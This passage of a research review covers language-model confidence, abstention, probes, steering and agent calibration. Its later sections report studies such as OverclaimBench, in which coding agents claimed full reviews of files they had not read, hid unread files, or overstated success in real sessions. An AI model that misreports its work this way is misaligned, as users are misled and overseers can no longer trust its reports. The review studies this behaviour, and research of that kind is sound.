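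Given the payoffs, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 may have been right to go ahead without hints. A hint was worth at most half a point, so a model should go ahead whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. Sonnet scored 0.910 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.837, so they must have been right on most of the questions they attempted. There may have been few questions on which their chances were low enough for a hint to help. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli credits with regulating its choices, took hints on 14 percent of the questions and scored 0.803. Gemini 3 Flash went ahead almost every time and had the highest score among the models listed, 0.939.

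## Experiments on the link between confidence and action inside the model

Behavioural tests can show that a model's confidence and its choices are correlated, but not that one affects the other. MIRROR, for example, includes no measurements from inside the models it tests. With access to a model's internal numbers, researchers can look for a confidence signal before the model acts, change it, and see whether the model then acts differently.

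### Output probabilities, activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations and updates them in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, it converts the activations into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. If the model has to answer with a digit from 1 to 4, the probability of the digit it picks can serve as a confidence estimate.

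For options with scores *z*₁ to *z*₄, the probability of option *i* is

exp(*zᵢ*/τ) / [exp(*z*₁/τ) + … + exp(*z*₄/τ)].

With τ = 1, scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the first option a probability of 0.95. Raising τ makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change how the options rank. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probabilities matched its accuracy best with τ = 4.1, which would lower the 0.95 in this example to 0.47.

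A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is right. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a pattern of activations affects a model's behaviour. Researchers often average the activations separately for two kinds of example, such as confident and unconfident answers, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the difference to the model's activations while it works on a new question. If the model behaves differently, the pattern can influence its behaviour, though the pattern may represent more than the researchers intended.

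### Confidence measured before the choice

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods in a four-phase study. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain, so its confidence in this phase could not reflect a decision about abstaining. The contract game, which used fitted thresholds, lacked this safeguard.

The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining, to the same questions. The prompt included advice to be cautious and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Three other models took the same test. The table gives accuracy on answered questions, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the results differ slightly from the accuracy stated in the paper.

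| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Questions abstained on | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

Kumaran and colleagues then modelled the chance of abstaining as an S-shaped function of first-phase confidence, *C*:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp[(*C* − *T*)/*s*]).

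*T* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and *s* describes how gradually the abstention rate changes around that point. For GPT-4o, the estimated *T* was about 77 percent and the estimated *s* was 20 percentage points. Near the threshold, a ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

The slope is more certain than the threshold. The coefficients printed for the model that uses only confidence give a *T* of 2.746/4.871, or 56 percent. Either figure describes how GPT-4o responded to one cautious prompt. The prompt specified no payoffs, so there is no correct threshold for comparison.

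Confidence predicted abstention with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. GPT-4o was therefore not just avoiding questions that looked hard. At least for this model and this kind of question, the result is evidence against the third explanation, that the estimate plays no part in the choice.

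But confidence predicted abstention only weakly. Alone, it gave a pseudo-R-squared of 0.106, where 0 means predicting abstention no better than the overall rate does and 1 means predicting every choice perfectly. Adding question difficulty, the Wikipedia measure and the wording raised this only to 0.139.

GPT-4o also abstained on many questions for a small gain in accuracy. If its answers stayed the same between the two phases, it abstained on about 63 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 53 percent of those it had got right. Its output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of .746, so using them to choose which questions to answer could have worked much better. Assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, GPT-4o would have been right about 82 percent of the time if it had answered only the 43.4 percent of questions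 it was most confident about, compared with 69.1 percent on the questions it actually answered.

The four models are also a selected group. Kumaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B too, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions, too few to reveal much about what caused the abstentions. Models that almost never abstain are the most likely to fail confidently, so the results may not apply to the models that matter most here.

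### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They began with questions that it had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each one, they subtracted the probability of the abstention option from the probability of the best answer. They selected 25 questions with a large difference and 25 with a small one, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering vector. They added or subtracted this vector while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

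Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 percent. These figures are averages over eleven middle layers of the network. A change this large is good evidence that something along this direction in the activations helps control whether Gemma answers.

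It is less clear that this something is Gemma's estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues divided the effect of steering into two main routes, a change in how the model's confidence is spread over the options and a change in the policy that turns a given confidence into a choice. They attributed 67.1 percent to the first route and 26.2 percent to the second, and concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

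This result is hard to interpret because of how the first route was measured. The measure was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than the best answer. The measure therefore tracks almost the same quantity that determined whether Gemma abstained. It would account for most of the effect even if steering had made Gemma more willing to answer without making it any surer that it was right.

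The accuracy figures also suggest that steering changed Gemma's general willingness to answer. At the most cautious setting, Gemma answered 33.5 percent of the questions and got 59.2 percent of those right. At the least cautious setting, it answered 93 percent and got 53.7 percent right, so its accuracy was only 5.5 points lower even though it answered almost three times as many questions.

### Telling the model which threshold to use

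In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose the option of asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The models were to judge their confidence silently and reply with a single digit.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still helped predict their choices. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a statistical model that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R-squared from 0.105 to 0.241. The choices therefore depended on both the threshold and a confidence estimate that existed before the instruction.

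But none of the models applied the threshold as instructed. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a similar S-shaped curve to each model's choices. The table shows the stated threshold at which a model with 80 percent confidence would abstain half the time, and how far the threshold must rise to increase its abstention rate from 20 to 80 percent. The second number is calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Threshold at which it abstains half the time | Rise needed to go from 20% to 80% abstention |
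|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction exactly | 80% | 0 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 109 points |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 81 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points |

DeepSeek responded only gradually to the threshold, although it looks nearly ideal in the first column. At a fixed level of confidence, even raising the threshold from 0 to 100 percent would not take its abstention rate from 20 to 80 percent. Part of the reason may be that Kumaran and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's answers with some randomness, while the other models always gave their most probable answer. GPT-4o was too cautious, often abstaining when its confidence was well above the threshold. These faults fit the second explanation, a wrong or unresponsive threshold, although GPT-4o erred in the safe direction.

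Gemma followed the thresholds only after Kumaran and colleagues reworded the prompt. With the original prompt, it abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. Whether Gemma used the threshold therefore depended on wording that should make no difference, and an operator who had tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma ignores its confidence.

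These models responded more than those in RiskEval. One possible reason is that the prompt stated the threshold, so the models did not have to work it out from payoffs. Not answering was also more attractive, since it meant getting expert advice instead of leaving a blank.

The fourth phase also shows why it matters when researchers measure confidence. GPT-4o's abstention correlated at −0.69 with its confidence in the first phase and at −0.91 with the probability of its best answer in the fourth. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the later measure already reflected the threshold and the decision. A study that measures confidence only at the moment of choice may therefore overstate how rational the choice was.

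### What stated confidence measures

In all four models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than output probabilities did, with AUROCs of .533 to .604 compared with .631 to .746. But the two measures predicted GPT-4o's free choices to abstain about equally well. Adding output probabilities to the other predictors gave a pseudo-R-squared of .153, adding stated confidence gave .148, and adding both gave .215.

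Kumaran and colleagues looked for other possible influences on the choice in Gemma's activations just before it answered. A probe on these activations predicted later abstention with an AUROC of .77, even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. The extra information did not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right. A second probe, trained to predict correctness, reached only .59, and its output predicted abstention no better than chance once the researchers removed what the confidence measures already captured.

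Kumaran examined this further in the follow-up study that found stated confidence to be a better guide to later commitment than to correctness. Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the output probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for predicting correctness was 0.49, about chance.

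The follow-up also used probes on Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it was told it could abstain. One probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, while another predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because the model's state determines its decision, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. But the two probes also used nearly unrelated directions in the activations. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained.

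This fits earlier evidence, summarized in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), that a model stores a confidence signal at the first token after its answer and uses it later if someone asks for a confidence rating.

If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, the three explanations need a qualification. They assume that a model has an estimate of its chance of success, whether or not it uses it, but the signal that best predicts its actions may be only weakly related to success. Lowering a model's stated confidence would then not necessarily make it more careful, unless training also changed that signal. A model whose actions match its stated confidence could also still choose poorly which tasks to attempt.

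### Errors that stated confidence misses

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal errors that its stated confidence does not. They gave four small models from the Qwen and Llama families arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. They placed a wrong result in an earlier step of the conversation, such as a number ten times too large, and had the model continue from there. They tested one of the models both with and without reasoning.

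Goel and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish conversations with a planted error from clean ones. The probes did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, and the result held on problems left out of training. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from the training data.

The models' activations contained information about a planted error that their stated confidence barely reflected. When they answered without reasoning, the models never hedged. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the scores were either very low or very high, and the error rates in the two groups were indistinguishable.

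However, the same probes could not predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues treat this gap between detecting an error and predicting failure as their main result, but the test was weak because it compared only conversations that contained an error, and a good error detector should give all of those a high score. They did not report a probe trained to predict failure.

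The number of failures was also small. The published percentages for Qwen3-4B correspond to 86 problems in each condition. Without reasoning, the model solved only 25 of them when there was no planted error, so the planted errors could have caused at most 25 failures. An AUROC based on so few cases could easily be off by 0.1.

Acting on the probe's warnings helped little. Reminding Qwen2.5-3B to check the earlier work turned none of 65 answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Having the model redo the suspect step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Goel and colleagues claim only that the error can be read from the activations, not that the models use this information or that it causes the wrong answers.

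*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for errors that a model makes by itself. In 200 samples of reasoning by Qwen2.5-3B, a probe separated correct from incorrect samples with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that saw only the text. In 65 percent of the incorrect samples, the model stated high confidence while the probe indicated an error. Steering the model away from the error direction did not meaningfully improve its accuracy, and neither did three other methods. A signal that an answer is wrong doesn't supply the right answer. It could still be useful for deciding when to ask for help, but that would need a different test.

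These studies show that a model may have an internal sign of error even when it states high confidence. The third explanation therefore remains possible, since the model might have a usable signal and not use it. But neither study gave the models a choice between going ahead and asking for help, so they provide no direct evidence about how models make that choice.

### Needing a tool and calling one

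Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, did study such a choice. They gave four small Qwen and Llama models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They also had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as necessary for that model if it failed even once. Like MIRROR's definition of a weak domain, this measure depends on each model's own ability, but it applies to single questions rather than whole domains.

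The models' choices disagreed with this measure on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B answered 39 percent of the arithmetic problems without the calculator when it needed it, a mistake that resembles a confident failure. Qwen3-8B did this on only 3.5 percent, but it used the calculator unnecessarily on 38 percent, which does not resemble a confident failure.

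Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked fairly well in many parts of the network, though the probe for need did worse on factual questions. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model starts its reply, the two probes used nearly unrelated directions. If the decision to call the tool simply followed from the need for it, the directions should have been similar.

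In most of the mismatches, the first probe was right about the need for a tool but the model acted otherwise. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that the models usually recognise the need but fail to act on it, which would support the third explanation.

That conclusion treats the probe's output as the model's own belief. But Cheng and colleagues trained the probe to give the right answer, so it should make fewer mistakes than the model's choices. Most of the remaining mismatch will then appear to arise between belief and action. The probe may also compute an estimate that the model itself never makes. In arithmetic, for example, it could predict difficulty just from activations that represent the length of the numbers and the operations involved. Cheng and colleagues note that the need for a tool was harder to predict for factual questions, whose wording gives fewer clues.

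Cheng and colleagues also let the probe control the choice, forcing a tool call when it indicated a need and blocking the call when it didn't. The remaining mismatch is then the probe's error rate. For comparison, the table includes the mismatch for a model that never used the tool, calculated from the full set of questions. The other figures come from questions kept out of the probe's training.

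| Model and questions | Mismatch with the model's own choices | If it never used the tool | If the probe chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The largest improvement, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, came mostly from using the calculator less. Never using it would have removed most of the mismatch, though that would be a poor policy where accuracy matters. The Llama results are better evidence that the activations contain useful information about individual questions. The probe cut Llama's mismatch by roughly half or more, and neither always using the tool nor never using it would have done nearly as well.

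Two other studies found readable signals of this kind. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that the signals predicted which tasks a model would fail without tools before it started its reply, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) got weaker results on steps from the Nemotron dataset. Its probe for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, identified 74 percent of the steps that required a tool but also wrongly flagged 23 percent of those that did not.

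Models' activations thus often seem to contain information about when the model needs help. To show that a model ignores this information, researchers would also have to show that the model can use it. Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to testing this than probes alone do, because steering changed the model's choice.

### Belief and action in a maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, the smaller GPT-OSS model, as an agent in a maze drawn in text. It had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned about it, and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

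The researchers trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. From its moves, they inferred how much it valued each situation. This let them calculate how much value each move lost, which they call its regret, and split it into two parts. One part is the value lost because the model doesn't know the situation for certain. The other, the belief-action gap, is the value lost when the model doesn't choose the best move given its beliefs.

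In their worked example, an agent that is unsure of its position moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average over the places it might be. Moving up would have been worth 3.95, the most of any single move. If the agent had known its position before choosing, it could have expected 5.34. Its total regret is 5.34 − 2.47 = 2.87. The belief-action gap accounts for 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 of this, and uncertainty about its position accounts for the other 1.39.

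Okcu and colleagues compared the moves gpt-oss-20b made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to choose immediately.

| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the gap, even though the model's beliefs became harder to read. The probe identified the agent's exact position in 34.8 percent of new situations before reasoning but only 13.1 percent after it. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

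The size of the fall is uncertain because the inferred values were not very accurate. They predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a move can look inconsistent with the model's preferences when it isn't. Values that fit the moves better also tend to produce a smaller gap, so the better fit after reasoning may explain part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268.

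In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. It appears to have had this information without acting on it. But three cases are few, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved.

The study is only indirect evidence about the three explanations, because the beliefs are about the maze, not the model's own ability. It shows that a model can fail to use what it knows about its surroundings. This makes it more plausible that a model could also fail to use what it knows about itself, but doesn't demonstrate it.

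Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves, most effectively by adding a sentence to its reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

Changing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where they could easily read how settled the model's decision was. A steering vector meant to produce a particular move did so in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from a different decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases.

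Steering had a far larger effect on Gemma's abstention than on the maze agent, probably in part because the tasks were different. Gemma replied with a single digit immediately after the token where Kumaran and colleagues changed its activations. The maze agent typically wrote well over a thousand tokens of reasoning before it moved. An edit near the end of that reasoning left most of the text and its activations unchanged, so the model could still use them.

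Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that steering may not work when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Their evidence that an internal signal controls whether a model answers therefore applies most directly to short factual questions. Agents that reason at length may depend more on what they have already written.

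## Confidence during long tasks and in working agents

An agent that works for an hour gets evidence about its chances of success that a model answering a single question doesn't get. For example, a test fails, a file is missing, or a promising search leads nowhere. An agent that was too optimistic at the start could still avoid a serious failure if it noticed in time that the work was going badly.

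An agent's average confidence across tasks can help check whether it uses such evidence well. Suppose it will complete 30 of 100 tasks. If it is calibrated, its estimated chances of success average 0.30 at the start. Halfway through each task, it should be more confident about some and less about others, but the average should still be 0.30 because it will still complete 30 tasks. If the average drifts up or down, the estimates were miscalibrated at some point.

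### An estimate after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, a limit that rarely constrained it. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. It gave a final estimate after submitting its answer and reflecting on it.

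All the models Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the four reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, both in overconfidence and in predicting which tasks they would complete. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise found that reasoning had almost no effect on calibration when agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks.

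The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on problems they went on to solve than on problems they went on to fail. This difference improved their discrimination at first. Later, their confidence in the failing attempts caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models then improved significantly when they reflected on the finished answer. They may have had useful information that their running estimates left out, or the request to reflect may have led them to check the answer for the first time.

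This experiment tested monitoring but not control, because Barkan and colleagues did not ask the models to decide whether to continue. If the models' choices had followed their stated confidence, as they did in the contract game, the Sonnet models would have had less and less reason to stop as a failing attempt went on.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run it. During the work, it reviewed the first agent's progress. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of this last review,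 it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table shows the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets. Some of the averages are calculated from the published overconfidence figures.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (.62) | 99% (.53) | 64% (.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (.53) | 87% (.49) | 58% (.62) |
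| Halfway | 63% (.51) | 80% (.64) | 37% (.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (.53) | 67% (.64) | 17% (.52) |
| After the work | 73% (.58) | 77% (.51) | 61% (.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (.55) | 62% (.57) | 47% (.64) |

Gemini's finished patches succeeded 22 percent of the time, but its average estimate for them was 77 percent. Before starting, it had estimated a chance of success near 100 percent for almost every task. If a success gains as much as a failure loses, an agent should accept work with more than a 50 percent chance of success. An agent relying on either average estimate would therefore accept work that fails nearly four times in five.

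For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. But the differences are small, and none is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, the earlier estimates would still do better for all three models about one time in eight by chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the first estimate was 45 percent because the agent didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a patch that looked sensible but turned out to fail.

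During the work, confidence fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and in those that failed. Claude's average confidence dropped to 17 percent, then was 61 percent once there was a finished patch to review. Its true success rate was 27 percent throughout, so these swings fail the check described above.

The direction is also the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues found for the Sonnet models. This may be because the Sonnet models judged their own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent review partial work and asked it about signs of confusion. Unfinished work can show such signs even when it is going well.

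Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so they didn't separate the two any better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Those estimates would separate good patches from bad better than before, but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. The bug search also cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

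### When doubt becomes informative

Estimates made at the end of a task can be much better than these. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that required searching the web and reading pages. The models stated their confidence at every step. At the end, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on output probabilities exceeded 0.60 on average.

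The models were also badly overconfident. Halfway through, their confidence averaged 77 percent, but their success rate was 31 percent. At the end, their confidence still averaged 65 percent.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak relation between early confidence and correctness to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 87 percent of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Confidence in a line of search does little to predict whether the final answer is correct if the agent later abandons that line. Confidence was almost unrelated to correctness before the last change of direction, and the relation grew stronger after it.

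The agent's confidence is therefore little help to an operator who wants to stop failing research attempts early. Halfway through an attempt, treating confidence below 90 percent as a warning caught 96 percent of failures, but only 64 percent of the warnings were correct. Stopping attempts at random would have been right almost as often, since 62 percent of all attempts failed. At the end of an attempt, the same cut-off caught 76 percent of failures, and 88 percent of the warnings were correct.

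Mid-task confidence was more useful in command-line work, where an agent's actions change files and are harder to abandon. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The near-chance results that Kaddour and colleagues got from finished patches therefore can't be due to software work in general. A more likely reason is that their reviewers could only read the patch and the code around it, while the Terminal-Bench agents had seen the results of their work.

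A model whose confidence separates its successes from its failures across many tasks may also just know which tasks are hard, and be unable to notice when a particular attempt is going wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that a small model trained to predict its results could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent needs the second ability to decide whether to give up on its current approach and start again.

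In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes of an agent's activations could predict failure from its first round of interaction, substantially earlier than methods that used only the agent's visible behaviour. As with the probes in earlier experiments, this doesn't show that the agent can use the information in its activations.

### Estimates from newer models

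Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or early 2026. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on command-line tasks, and two much smaller models. Each model read a task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. The researchers then compared these estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts at each task in two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The predicted success rates below are the actual rates plus the published overconfidence.

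| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on TBLite and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Most of that difference comes from how well the models did the tasks. GLM-5.2's actual success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its predicted rate was only about 6 points higher. On one task, which involved an authenticated network connection, both models predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

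Even GLM-5.2's estimates were not very informative about individual tasks. Suvarna and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. All three models would have scored better if they had predicted their overall success rate for every task. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, but would have scored 0.198 (0.728 × 0.272) by always predicting its actual success rate of 0.728. The smaller models scored 0.30 to 0.40 and would have scored about 0.25.

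Qwen3.5-9B sometimes predicted correctly that it would probably fail, but then rated its failed attempts as successes. On one task it predicted an 18 percent chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes. This is a single example that Suvarna and colleagues chose to publish, but it resembles the optimism Kaddour and colleagues found in reviewers of finished patches.

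### False reports of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents accurately report how much of a job they did. The agents had to review a collection of files in each of five scenarios, which included a security audit of a billing service, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments program. Each collection fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

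Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' production coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Smyth and colleagues used the record of each run to determine which files the agent had read. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. An AI judge then compared this record with the agent's final reply and saved report.

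By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, they misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files. The table gives results for six models and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of these, claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
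|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Better calibration wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from falsely reporting what it did. When an agent starts a task alone, the outcome is still uncertain, and it can fail even if its estimate was accurate. A task with a 70 percent chance of success still fails three times in ten. But whether the agent opened a file is already settled and recorded in its transcript, so it can report this correctly without knowing anything about its abilities.

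Conversely, an agent might be far too confident, fail, and report the failure honestly. That would count towards MIRROR's confident failure rate (CFR) but would not mislead anyone about the result.

An agent that reports failures as successes should be more confident before it acts, because a user who wrongly thinks a task succeeded may rely on the result instead of redoing the task or asking someone else. Suppose a success is worth +1, declining is worth 0, a reported failure is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −9. The probability of success above which the agent should go ahead is then 0.5 if it always reports its failures and 0.9 if it always hides them. An operator should therefore give less work to an agent that doesn't report its failures, even if it is just as capable as one that does.

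Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to test whether the unread material mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more, 77 percent, but their users knew the reviews were incomplete.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined most of them by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The benchmark doesn't show whether an agent meant to mislead or had lost track of what it had read.

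Developers have begun testing for such claims themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and risks, include scores for false claims of completion. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it assigns work to, without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. In 2025, OpenAI reported that training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure had reduced the kind of false claims o3 made. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete runs.

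False or unsupported claims are also common in real use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one such claim in 37 percent of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for severe cases in 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. The two figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, however minor.

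Some of these claims are overconfident predictions stated as facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent changed some code and told a developer that the change ensured certain database tables would exist, but it hadn't established that the change worked. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69 percent overstated success in some way.

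Models can also understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a label for the stage the task had reached. GPT-6 Astra gave the right label every time in the middle of a task but only 48 percent of the time once the task was complete, after the researchers corrected for a formatting problem. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse at the end. When these models mislabeled a finished task, they always named an earlier stage. They may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the problem was solved.

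### Steps that agents leave out

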